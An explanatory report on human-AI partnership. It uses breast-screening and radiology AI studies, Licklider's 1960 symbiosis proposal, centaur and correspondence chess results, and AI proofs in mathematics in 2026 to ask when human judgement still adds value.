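# Human-AI partnership in cognitive work and the place of human judgement

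## What it means to share cognitive work with a machine

Human-AI partnership is an arrangement in which a person and an artificial intelligence both contribute to the same intellectual task and the result depends on both. The idea predates today's AI systems. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should supply goals and ideas while computers did the searching and calculating. The two main questions are whether such pairs do better work than a person or a machine alone, and whether human judgement still matters as the machines improve. "Partnership", "better" and "matter" each have several meanings, so this report defines them first. Medical imaging is the running example because researchers have studied it on a large scale and AI now fills every role there, from accessory to sole reader of a scan.

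### Four ways to read a scan

Screening mammograms are breast X-rays used to look for cancer in women without symptoms. In Europe, the standard of care is for two radiologists, doctors who interpret medical images, to read each one, according to the trade site MedTech Dive. Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast screening, estimates that around 97% are normal.

In the simplest arrangement, the computer is a tool. A radiologist uses software to enlarge an image and put the previous scan beside it, but the radiologist alone judges whether there is a cancer. Computer-aided detection, on sale since the early 2000s, is a borderline case because it marks regions for the doctor to look at but doesn't rate how suspicious they are.

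Partnership begins when the machine produces an answer of its own, and either that answer or the person's can change the outcome. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women in the German screening programme, some screened with Vara's software and some without. With the software, the radiologist first reads the scan without AI marks on the image. If the radiologist finds nothing and the model's score is very high, an alert shows the suspicious area, and the radiologist keeps or changes the verdict. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their reading 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have gone unfound, which may be a little generous,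 since a second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also corrected the software, finding 20 cancers among scans it had tagged as normal.

People can also influence the machine. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model revised its prediction after receiving the radiologist's answer and confidence, and in some cases it reached the right answer only with that help.

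In supervision, the machine does the task and a person checks the result. At Northwestern, a twelve-hospital health system in Illinois, a model drafted a report on each X-ray within seconds and the radiologist checked and edited it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 such reports with the same number of earlier ones by the same radiologists. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, and colleagues who rated a sample blind found no difference in accuracy. In the median chest report, the radiologists' changes came to about three words for every ten in the draft, and for other X-rays about six, though some of those changes will have been stylistic. With this much editing, supervision comes close to partnership, but the person's job is still to catch the machine's mistakes.

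Under full automation, no radiologist reviews the case. In September 2026 Vara announced a European certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the software reports the scans it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist seeing them. At least one radiologist still reads every other scan. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women with symptoms, and Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the system immediately.

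Actual programmes combine these arrangements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, describes software that acts as an independent second reader, software whose score determines how many people read a scan, and software that only annotates the image. When scores determine the number of readers, women in the same programme may get quite different amounts of human attention.

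AI agents are programs that plan and act on a user's behalf. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort them by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that designers choose this role and can choose it separately from what the agent is able to do. For example, a weak agent may run unattended on a simple job while a strong one has to ask before every step. By this argument, the four arrangements are not a ranking of machine ability. Vara's history fits the argument rather well. Its software was a partner in the German study and is a sole reader under the new certificate, which the company credits more to the monitoring system around the model than to the model itself.

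### The human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person with a formal role in a process that a machine largely runs, whether or not that person affects the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes this role for a radiologist reading head scans. The radiologist is competent to interpret both the image and the software's output, has discretion to accept, ignore or override that output, and is responsible for the diagnosis. All of this can be true even if the radiologist agrees with the software every time.

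The person may also have a less direct role. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) grades AI applications from pure assistance, where nothing further happens until the user confirms, to a level it calls "human-out-of-the-loop". Vara describes European law as requiring a human "on the loop" in high-risk uses. Its monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection rate and recall rate (the share of women whom the programme calls back for more tests) and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the rates leave set limits. The person in this role monitors the overall process and never sees the scans that the software has cleared.

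People can therefore remain responsible for work even as they do less of it. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes three versions of the job in 2035. In the first, software acts as a co-pilot. In the second, it drafts reports that the radiologist validates. In the third, it reads alone and humans audit it. The radiologist remains the accountable authority in all three, although only some radiologists keep full authority in the third. The number of radiologists grows in the co-pilot version and falls in the other two.

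### The partner at the end of 2026

Machines can now do demanding cognitive work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services, Google's system found 54% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, while the first human reader found 44%. The system cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women. When 12 sites used it live, staff still had to reset its threshold because the scans there differed from the earlier ones. Outside imaging, general-purpose models write prose and code and work as agents. In 2025, Feng and colleagues listed agents that repaired software, shopped online and operated a computer through its ordinary screen. The systems of late 2026 do such tasks for longer stretches and with less help.

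### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a radiologist reading 100 scans alone gets 80 right, and an AI alone gets 85 right. If they get 83 right together, that is augmentation, because the team does better than the person alone. The hospital would still do better using only the AI. If they get 88 right together, that is synergy, which many papers call complementarity, because the team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

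Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make the same distinction. They add that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams mean synergy, since otherwise one would just use whichever of the two is better alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity as L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}, where L is the error each makes on a set of cases. If the person makes 20 errors in 100 cases and the AI makes 15, a team with 88 right answers meets this condition because it makes only 12 errors, while a team with 83 makes 17 and does not.

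| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example, first team | 80 | 85 | 83 | Augmentation only |
| Invented example, second team | 80 | 85 | 88 | Synergy |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |

The last two rows are real results from one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. This is an after-the-fact guess about two tasks, but it would explain why the same kind of help produced synergy on the bird task and only augmentation on the review task.

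Augmentation is a weak test when the machine is better than the person. A radiologist who copied the AI's answer every time would score 85, five more than before, while contributing nothing. To reach 88, the radiologist has to correct the AI on three more scans than they wrongly overrule it on. The conditions under which people can do that need a separate section.

Clinical trials often measure only augmentation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. In one group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. This is strong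 evidence of augmentation, but no group had the AI reading alone, so the trial can't show whether there was synergy. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of stored German scans that points to synergy. The AI settled the cases where it was confident, radiologists took the uncertain ones, and the combination beat either alone. A known weakness of using stored scans this way is that nobody followed up the women whom only the AI would have flagged.

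Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation, where the team outperforms the person alone, may be the right thing to measure when law or safety rules out full automation. Synergy, where the team outperforms both the person and the machine, doesn't guarantee quality because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, it is a relative measure. If a person gets 30 scans right, a machine gets 35, and together they get 40, they have achieved synergy, even if 40 is too few for patients to rely on. Synergy also doesn't account for the hours the team spent, and an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients.

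### Three parts of judgement

People who defend the human role in these teams usually appeal to judgement. The word covers three abilities: assessing what is true in a case, choosing which questions are worth pursuing, and deciding what counts as a good outcome.

All the percentages so far measure the ability to judge what is true, such as whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. Machines are strongest at this kind of judgement.

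A person can choose the question before the machine starts work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. In their data, the software is used only after a clinician has suspected a clot from symptoms and risk factors and ordered the scan. Even perfect software would do little for a patient whose doctor never thought of a clot. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, build an economic model in which thinking tools replace skill in carrying out a task but always complement the ability to see what is worth starting or improving. That conclusion depends on how the model divides the labour, and AI that spots opportunities by itself would weaken it.

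Setting the thresholds for an AI tool involves deciding what counts as a good result. Vara's models give each scan a score between 0 and 1, and the developers set the cut-offs so that about 60% of scans receive the "normal" tag and 1.5% can trigger an alert. A lower alert threshold would find more cancers but also alarm more healthy women. In the German study, AI support was associated with a rise in detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. More than half of that rise was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become invasive. Years of follow-up can show how many would have, but deciding how many unnecessary treatments are worth accepting to prevent one invasive cancer is a value judgement that no accuracy score can settle.

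So a process may depend on a person for one of these abilities and not for another. Under autonomous triage, no radiologist judges whether a cleared scan is normal, but people still decide which women the system may screen and how far its numbers may drift. The radiologist in the German programme has nearly the opposite job, which is mostly to say what the images show. A binding national guideline fixes which images to take and who confers when a reader finds something suspicious. The claim that we still need human judgement can therefore be true of the committee that wrote the guideline but false of the doctor reading the scans, or the other way round.

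### Four senses in which judgement stays relevant

Human judgement can stay relevant in four senses. First, it makes the result better than the machine would produce alone. Second, the person really decides, in that their own assessment can change the outcome and sometimes does. Third, the person remains able to do the task, or at least to check it, without the machine's help. Fourth, the person's involvement is worth the money, time and delay.

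Radiologists who read the scans that Vara's software had tagged as normal found more cancers, but the reading took many hours and led to many unnecessary recalls. The AI group had 154,891 of these scans, and radiologists found 20 cancers in them that the software would have missed. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan, which comes to roughly 1,680 hours for one reader, or about 84 hours per cancer, and the German programme uses two readers. They also recalled 1,905 women from this group, about 95 for each cancer found, whereas more than one in three of the women they recalled after accepting an alert had the disease. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving these scans unread, detection was still 16.7% above the group without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and recalls fell by 15%. The simulation was done after the fact, in a study that Vara funded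 and that did not assign women at random. Even if its results are accurate, they do not settle whether 84 hours is too much to spend on finding one cancer.

It is hard to observe whether a person working with a machine is really making the decisions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 389 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans for lung clots. In the first year after the software arrived, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, though their formal authority had not changed. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, in which case they were still deciding, and deciding better. Or they may have drifted into deferring to the software, a habit known as automation bias. The researchers say the drop fits either explanation. Radiologists also varied widely, with some still rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting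 nearly all.

The radiologists at Northwestern clearly made decisions, since they rewrote a good part of the AI drafts, and working this way saved time. The study doesn't show whether their edits improved the reports, because the blind raters compared edited reports with reports written from scratch and never graded the raw drafts.

Human competence can matter most in work where people usually seem least needed. Vara compares its breast-screening software to an autopilot that handles the long run of normal scans, with monitoring to tell radiologists when to take back control. A radiologist might ordinarily add little to those scans and cost a good deal. But if the monitored numbers drift, the whole site returns to full human reading, and the plan works only if the radiologists there can still read a full load of mammograms, including the many normal ones the software had been handling.

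## People for ideas, machines for processing: the argument and its test in chess

In 1960, using a computer meant writing a problem out in full, giving it to a programmer and coming back later for a printout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a general trying to direct a battle this way. The general formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, and the general gets a twenty-foot sheet of numbers after the battle is over. Licklider wanted a machine that people could think with, much as they would with a colleague who has different skills, and that could help while they were still working out what the problem was.

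### Licklider's division of labour

In Licklider's proposal, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge what the machine produces. They also handle the rare situations that nobody programmed for. The computer turns a hypothesis into a model, tests the model against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the clerical work between decisions. It can suggest a course of action when there is enough data for a formal statistical analysis. It also does some diagnosis and pattern recognition, but only in a "clearly secondary status". So people share the work of judging what is true with the machine, but people alone choose the questions and decide what counts as a good outcome.

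His evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures, because each experiment measured the noise differently, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he was choosing problems by how much clerical work they involved.

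Licklider observed only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. His observations are decent evidence that machines could save a researcher a lot of time, and perhaps free the researcher to attempt better problems. They are not evidence that the ideas had to come from a person, because no machine in 1957 could have produced any.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to automate fully but couldn't. People in those systems do the work that couldn't be automated, and they are there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. Some of today's humans in the loop are arguably in the same position, such as a radiologist whose job is to read the scans that the software can't settle.

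He did not expect the partnership to last for ever. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He claimed that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He predicted "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

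### Lists of what each does best

This proposal grew out of an older habit of listing the strengths of people and machines side by side. The best-known list comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

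Several of the human entries are now out of date. Long-term storage passed to machines early, though in 1960 Licklider still expected the human partner to remember that somebody had done relevant work around 1947 and roughly which journal had printed it. People now use search engines for that. Software also detects faint patterns in mammograms. Judgement has stayed on the human side longest, partly because there is no agreed way to score it.

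Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, raised a deeper objection in 2002. They argued that such lists rest on the assumptions that human and machine strengths are fixed and that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest. In practice, they said, automation changes the remaining work by giving people new things to monitor and new ways to go wrong. Designers should therefore, in their view, ask how people and machines will work together before asking who gets which task. The radiologists who came to reject far fewer of the lung clots their software flagged went through this kind of change. A list drawn up when the software arrived would have included independent judgement among the radiologists' strengths, though many of them soon gave it up, for good or bad reasons.

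The division still has defenders. In 2018 the information scientist Mohammad Jarrahi proposed that AI should handle complexity, meaning problems with too many variables for a person to analyse, while people handle uncertainty and equivocality. Equivocality means that the parties disagree about what the facts mean or what the aim is. His proposal improves on Fitts's list in one respect, because more computing does not settle a disagreement over aims. His claim about uncertainty looks weaker, since machines can learn to estimate odds from incomplete information.

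### The argument in four premises

The case for partnership needs all of the following to be true:

1. People are better at ideas, and machines are better at processing.
2. Hard problems need both.
3. The difference lasts as machines improve.
4. A team can join the two contributions without losing more than it gains.

In 1960 few people would have disputed that people had the ideas or that hard problems needed a lot of processing. The obvious weak point is the claim that this difference between people and machines will last, and Licklider himself expected it to last only for a limited time. A defender can still argue that people don't have to be better at ideas in general, as long as they have some good ones that the machine would miss or catch some of its errors. A separate economic argument holds that a person who is worse at everything may still be worth employing while machine time is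 scarce, but that concerns cost, not the quality of the result.

The premise that the person's and the machine's contributions can be combined gets less attention and can fail just as easily. Suppose a person's idea is better than the machine's in five cases out of 100. The team gains only if the person speaks up in those five and mostly keeps quiet in the other 95. If they can't tell which cases are which, the team can easily lose more from under-reliance (rejecting the machine when it is right) than it gains from the five good ideas. Working with a person also takes time. In 1960 Licklider worried that computers were too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, and he suggested sharing each computer among many users. Computers have since become cheap, but waiting for a person still slows the work.

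### Ways of joining the work

How much a team loses depends on how it divides the task. In the simplest arrangement, the AI gives advice and the person decides what to do with it, as German radiologists did with Vara's alerts. This helps only when the person can tell good advice from bad.

A team can also split the cases, as in autonomous triage of mammograms, where the machine decides some alone and a person takes the rest. Neither has to check the other's work, but somebody has to write the rule that assigns each case, and cases that the machine gets wrong with high confidence will never reach a person.

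In interleaved work, the person and the machine pass one problem back and forth in small steps, each building on what the other has done. This is closest to what Licklider described, and it's how many programmers use a coding assistant. Researchers have found that some management consultants split tasks with AI and others interleave. Interleaving takes the most human time, because the person is present at every step.

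In the newest arrangement, one person directs many AI agents. Licklider observed that instructions to computers specify the steps to follow, while instructions to people specify a goal, and he considered this mismatch one of the most serious obstacles to symbiosis. Agents now accept goals in ordinary language, so that obstacle has largely gone. The new difficulty is that several agents can produce more work than one person can read, let alone judge.

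### Chess as a test

Chess suits this argument because every game has a result and an engine (a chess-playing program) can enter the same event alone. Researchers can therefore look for synergy as well as augmentation. Chess is also a narrow test because its rules fix what counts as a good outcome, so the person can contribute only by judging which move is best and choosing which lines of play to analyse.

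In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million possible moves a second. In a 2010 essay, he judged that matches between people and machines had been interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards.

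Kasparov's own alternative was to let people and computers play on the same side. He reasoned that computers are good where people are weak and the other way round, which is nearly the same as the first premise. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in what he called advanced chess. Each player had a PC with a chess engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. The computer would catch tactical blunders, the short-term oversights that lose a piece, so the players could concentrate on strategy. Kasparov expected human creativity to matter more this way.

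A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The computer augmented the weaker player more than the stronger one, but the sample is tiny and the players had little time to consult their machines. Nobody entered an engine by itself, so the match couldn't show whether either man was adding anything to his computer. Polhill (1998), a newspaper column in *Chess*, called the event "utterly futile" and claimed that the only decent chess came in the five-minute playoff, when neither player had time to use a laptop.

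### The amateurs of 2005

The better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter, with any combination of people and computers. Centaurs (teams with a person in charge) could play against engines running alone. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had two entries, running on 16 and 32 processors. Both were eliminated in the main section, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). By Kasparov's account, Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

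The winners, ZackS, were two amateurs from New Hampshire, a 24-year-old database administrator and a 28-year-old soccer coach. Their US ratings were 1381 and 1685, ordinary for club players. Kasparov's formula for the result was that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The winners' account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), supports the formula only in part. They did have a process, using three PCs and mainly two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man analysed different lines, and when one found something strong they went over it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to judge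 particular kinds of position, and they say they could see past an engine's "horizon", the depth at which its search stops.

But they had also prepared a great deal. In the decisive game against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they chose an opening that one of them had tried in hundreds of engine games. Their key idea, a pawn push on move 16, came from a correspondence game the same player had found some months before. At that point they had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov had used several. On move 23 they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first and chose a queen move because it made Dobrov's natural plan harder to carry out. So chess knowledge contributed a good deal to their win, though it was the kind gained through patient work, which a rating doesn't measure. They were weakest in very complex positions, where they lacked the time to resolve what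 the engines showed them.

One tournament victory is weak evidence for a general law about process, yet the formula has been widely repeated on the strength of it. Zor_champ, a team from the United Arab Emirates, won the second event in 2006 using Hydra's hardware, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Computing power evidently mattered too. At the sixth event, in 2007, a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 participants in the stage before the final, as ChessBase reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

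### Were the teams better than the engines?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead of the results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers all eight events in that series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. Using Stockfish 4, a stronger engine released in 2013, he measured how often each player chose the same move as Stockfish and the player's average error, meaning how much worse their moves were by Stockfish's evaluation.

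He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle players would have filled about half of the top places. When performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's moves, freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. When they were ranked by average error, freestyle players took slightly less than half of the top places.

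A player who usually finds the best move but occasionally makes a bad mistake would do well on matching and badly on average error, and that may be what happened to the teams. Time limits probably mattered too. A testing group gave the engines that did best on error two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. Stockfish at a fixed depth also can't detect the benefit of a plan if it appears beyond that depth, so if people were contributing very long plans, Regan's figures would understate their value. The data suggest that the best teams of 2005 to 2008 added something to the engines of the day, but not enough to show on every measure.

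A later tournament, held online in 2014, allows a more direct comparison. In each round, the thirty invited players could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament's director, gives the score after 18 of 29 rounds. Centaurs had played 96 games against unaided engines, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59, for 53.5 points to 42.5.

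The centaurs' lead is shaky, because a fair coin tossed 37 times will split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played each colour equally often and kept the same scoring rates, they would have taken about 54% of the points instead of 56%. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one.

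The lead also depended on the opponent. Thirty of the games were against a private engine called Cryptic, which two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful machines. The centaurs won four of these, lost four and drew 22. All of their advantage came from the other 66 games, mostly against Stockfish and Houdini, where they won 20 and lost nine. Some centaurs had several computers and a team of helpers, so this lead may reflect extra hardware as much as human insight. Anson Williams of England and his helpers won the tournament (Nickel, 2014, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*), but about five in six entrants were centaurs, so a centaur was likely to win anyway.

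Nickel acknowledged that a human partner had disadvantages. People need time to operate the engines and sometimes misread them or enter something wrong. An unaided engine keeps calculating during its opponent's thinking time and can answer an expected move at once. But people could decide how long to spend on a position, which variations to examine more deeply, which engine's evaluation to rely on, and which of several equally rated moves suited a long-term plan.

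### Strategy, or knowing which engine to trust

Kasparov thought the person supplied strategy, but the economist Tyler Cowen argues in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the human usually decided which program to follow when programs gave conflicting advice, rather than adding chess judgement.

In a game from the 2014 tournament that fits Cowen's account well, the useful skill was knowing when to doubt the engine Houdini. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have given a queen check that led to a win. Several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and he believed them and swapped pieces into a drawn ending. During the three and a half minutes Günes spent on the move, his opponent realised how strong the check was after noticing an engine called Komodo analysing it. When Nickel later tested the position, Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a faint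 preference for the check, while Stockfish took three minutes and Rybka, which had gone out of fashion, took five.

Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch reached a similar view by comparing the same people's results in human tournaments and freestyle events. They found no correspondence between the two and concluded that success as a centaur takes different skills, possibly technical ones such as configuring the engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, cite that finding and then try to isolate the skill using a simulated team with no real person in it.

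In the simulation, Maia, a program that learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur, takes the human role. Its partner is Leela, an engine that learned purely by playing itself. Both recommend a move each turn, and if they disagree, a "manager" picks one of the two. The team plays against Stockfish, and its score is the share of points it takes from 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a point. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers with a Maia and a Leela of roughly equal strength.

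| Who chooses between the two moves | Team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 0.35 |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.40 |
| A strong engine, at its best setting | 0.50 |
| A manager that learned from game results which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that simulates how the game will continue | 0.80 |

A random choice between the partners scored between Leela and Maia. The strong engine achieved synergy as manager, but making it stronger hardly helped. At full strength it would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but as manager it peaked at 0.50, probably because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. The trained manager did better, although it had access only to the position and not to the two recommended moves. It had learned which partner tended to do well in similar positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as a sign that knowing the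 partners matters more than superior knowledge of chess, although they also found that the trained manager had learned some chess.

This supports Cowen, but it would be hard for a person to copy. The researchers looked for simple features that the manager could use to decide whom to trust, such as the number of pieces left or the safety of the king, and no single feature had more than a small effect. In the early 1980s, researchers could say that machines were better at tactics and people were better at positions that depended on pawn structure. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that human-like and machine play still differed, but such concepts no longer explained where each partner was strong, and the difference didn't follow any rule that a player could keep in mind.

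They then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions and left Maia unchanged. With a modest gap in strength, both the expert and the trained manager still achieved synergy, but with larger gaps neither did. The oracle still achieved large gains while choosing Maia's move quite rarely. The weaker partner in these teams has a few very valuable moves to offer, but the managers couldn't identify them.

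The oracle's score overstates what a real team could gain by combining its partners' ideas. The oracle could simulate the actual opponent, so some of its gain came from knowing exactly how Stockfish would reply, which no manager in a real game knows. With that knowledge, it might have found plenty to choose from even between two partners of identical strength and style. The results for the lopsided teams still matter for the argument, because they suggest that a team can fail to combine its members' contributions even when those contributions still differ. A person may go on having good ideas that a much stronger machine would miss, but gain nothing from them because neither the person nor the machine can tell them from the person's bad ideas.

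### Correspondence chess and the end of the interim

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. This removes the centaurs' main handicap, lack of time. If human judgement still adds anything to chess, it ought to show here.

The most visible change is that almost every game now ends in a draw. The American correspondence chess league CCLA has tabulated the games of every world championship final from 1950 to 2022.

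| Final | Years | Games | Share drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–68 | 132 | 37% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 36% |
| 21st | 2005–08 | 105 | 69% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 88% |

The small fall at the end is misleading, because one competitor in the 32nd final lost 13 of 16 games. Without that player's games, at most four of the remaining 120 had a winner. In *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), the same tournament director puts the share of draws in many correspondence events at around 98%.

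The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) he describes how a human could contribute when human input still helped. In one game he reached a position that a respected opening book had analysed. Engines of the time rated the book's move highly because it left White a pawn ahead, although the resulting endgame was a dead draw. Edwards had worked out beforehand that a rook move led to a different endgame that White could win, and he won it on move 77. In another game, in 2017, his prepared move seemed to lose a piece, and it became clear only several moves later that White was winning. A month afterwards the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

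Edwards's example from the world final is less encouraging. Against the Russian player Sergey Osipov, he wanted to force a black pawn to advance to a square where it would harm Black's position. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring to get it as far as he needed for the next stage of his plan. That stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw at that point. The game was drawn after 119 moves. It may well be that no engine would have found his plan, but an engine would probably have drawn the game too. Edwards won the title with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

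He dates the change to the arrival, in the two years before he wrote, of engines that evaluate positions with neural networks. He ran his old games through these engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Players can also consult online databases that rate every opening move, which removes much of the advantage of the kind of preparation that beat Dobrov in 2005 and gave the centaurs their wins with White in 2014. He thinks people may still have a role in slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, which he tried against Osipov.

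Machines have also taken over the choice between engines. Cowen quotes a report on researchers at the AI company DeepMind who combined up to ten versions of its chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. The versions differed enough for the choice between them to matter again, and the system switched to another when one got stuck. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles that people can reason through but engines tend to misjudge.

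For roughly two decades, from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to about 2020, people could usefully help chess machines that were already better than they were. The benefit was already shrinking by 2014, when centaurs could only match an engine running on powerful hardware. The end date marks when the help stopped showing up in results, which doesn't prove that it had become worthless. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as many players suspect, near-perfect engines will draw with each other whatever their owners contribute.

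Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, rejects the idea that correspondence players now merely enter their engines' moves. He calls it a fantasy that someone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with correspondence grandmasters, and he challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. He attributes the draws to the great amount of time that every grandmaster now puts in. A simple experiment would be to give a novice a good computer, have them enter the engine's first choice every time, and count how many games they lose in a strong field. Until someone does this with enough games, the evidence is a 98% draw rate that both sides can explain.

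The federation's players can't tell who among them is best. In November 2025 thirteen of them, including ten correspondence grandmasters, began a tournament with a new scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. A player who draws with more material than the opponent gets three points and the opponent gets one, while a draw with equal material gives each player two. Nickel, who organised the event, wants to know whether this can separate players whom the old system leaves tied. The results might show that some people still get more out of their engines than others do, but not that they do better than the engines would alone, because no engine in the tournament is playing without a person.

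## Mathematics in 2026: who supplied the ideas

Chess could test only a small part of the premise that people are better at ideas, because its rules fix the problem in advance. Mathematicians decide which questions matter, invent the objects they study and look for new arguments, so mathematics seemed one of the fields where the premise was most likely to hold. In 2026, AI models produced proofs of several well-known open problems. Judging the human contribution to each proof means asking who chose the problem, found the key idea, checked the result and explained it.

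Companies seldom announce their failures, so the famous cases can't show how often models succeed. *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026), describes a fairer test called First Proof, which collects research problems whose contributors know the solution but have never posted it online. In its second batch, four AI systems attempted ten problems, using models that were public by 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. Seven problems received at least one solution that needed minor revisions at most. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Seven is the combined count, so any one system may have solved fewer. People also chose the problems and had already solved them, so First Proof measures the ability to prove results, not to think of ones worth proving.

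### What a computer can check

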